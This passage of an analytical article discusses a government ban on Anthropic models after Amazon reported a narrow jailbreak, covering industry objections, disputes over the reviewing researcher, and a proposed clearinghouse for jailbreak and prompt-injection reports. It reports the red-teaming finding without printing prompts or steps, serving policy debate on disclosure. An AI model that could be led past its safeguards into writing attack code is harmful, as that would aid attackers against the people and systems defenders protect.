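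Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter, organised by Stamos, asking the government to reverse the decision. They included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and argued that the restriction would hurt defenders more than attackers. There was some evidence that it would hurt defenders, since Mozilla had already used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, as Fortune reported in April. Stamos added that the behaviour Amazon had flagged didn't seem unique to Anthropic's models.

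Many of these critics had a personal interest in the decision because they would have lost a tool they wanted. A proof of concept meant for defensive use can also help an attacker. But the administration would have needed to show that Fable gave attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, and Stamos told Tech Policy Press that many publicly available models could do the same things. His interviewer noted that independent researchers who analysed Amazon's report had concluded that the jailbreak didn't reach the worst case, in which a model writes working attack code.

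Some officials focused on the researcher's motives. Anthropic had brought in a researcher to assess Amazon's findings who had helped the Defense Department set up its bug bounty, a description that fits Moussouris. According to Axios, the administration portrayed this researcher as a "radical Democrat". A fairer objection would have been that Anthropic had asked for the assessment. Whatever the researcher's politics and whoever requested the assessment, other specialists could check what Amazon's prompts did by reading them.

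Amazon does well on the four tests. It was testing a model that it hosts and is partly responsible for securing, and Stamos said he didn't think it had done anything wrong by doing the research. It had found a narrow jailbreak of the kind Anthropic had warned about, and the government responded as if Amazon had found something much worse. Other developers will have noticed that a competitor lost its best products for 19 days because of a true and fairly modest finding. In response, some may give outsiders less access. Others may remove abilities that defenders rely on, which is what the security leaders feared.

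A developer that hides its faults to avoid this outcome risks someone else finding them and describing them more harshly. It would be safer if regulators could tell a narrow jailbreak from an emergency. The government was already setting up a clearinghouse that would probably sort reports of jailbreaks, prompt injections and similar weaknesses. Specialists there could have rated Amazon's report before anyone withdrew a model, provided the government could find them. Axios reported doubts that it could, after several people left the White House and the national cybersecurity agency was sidelined.
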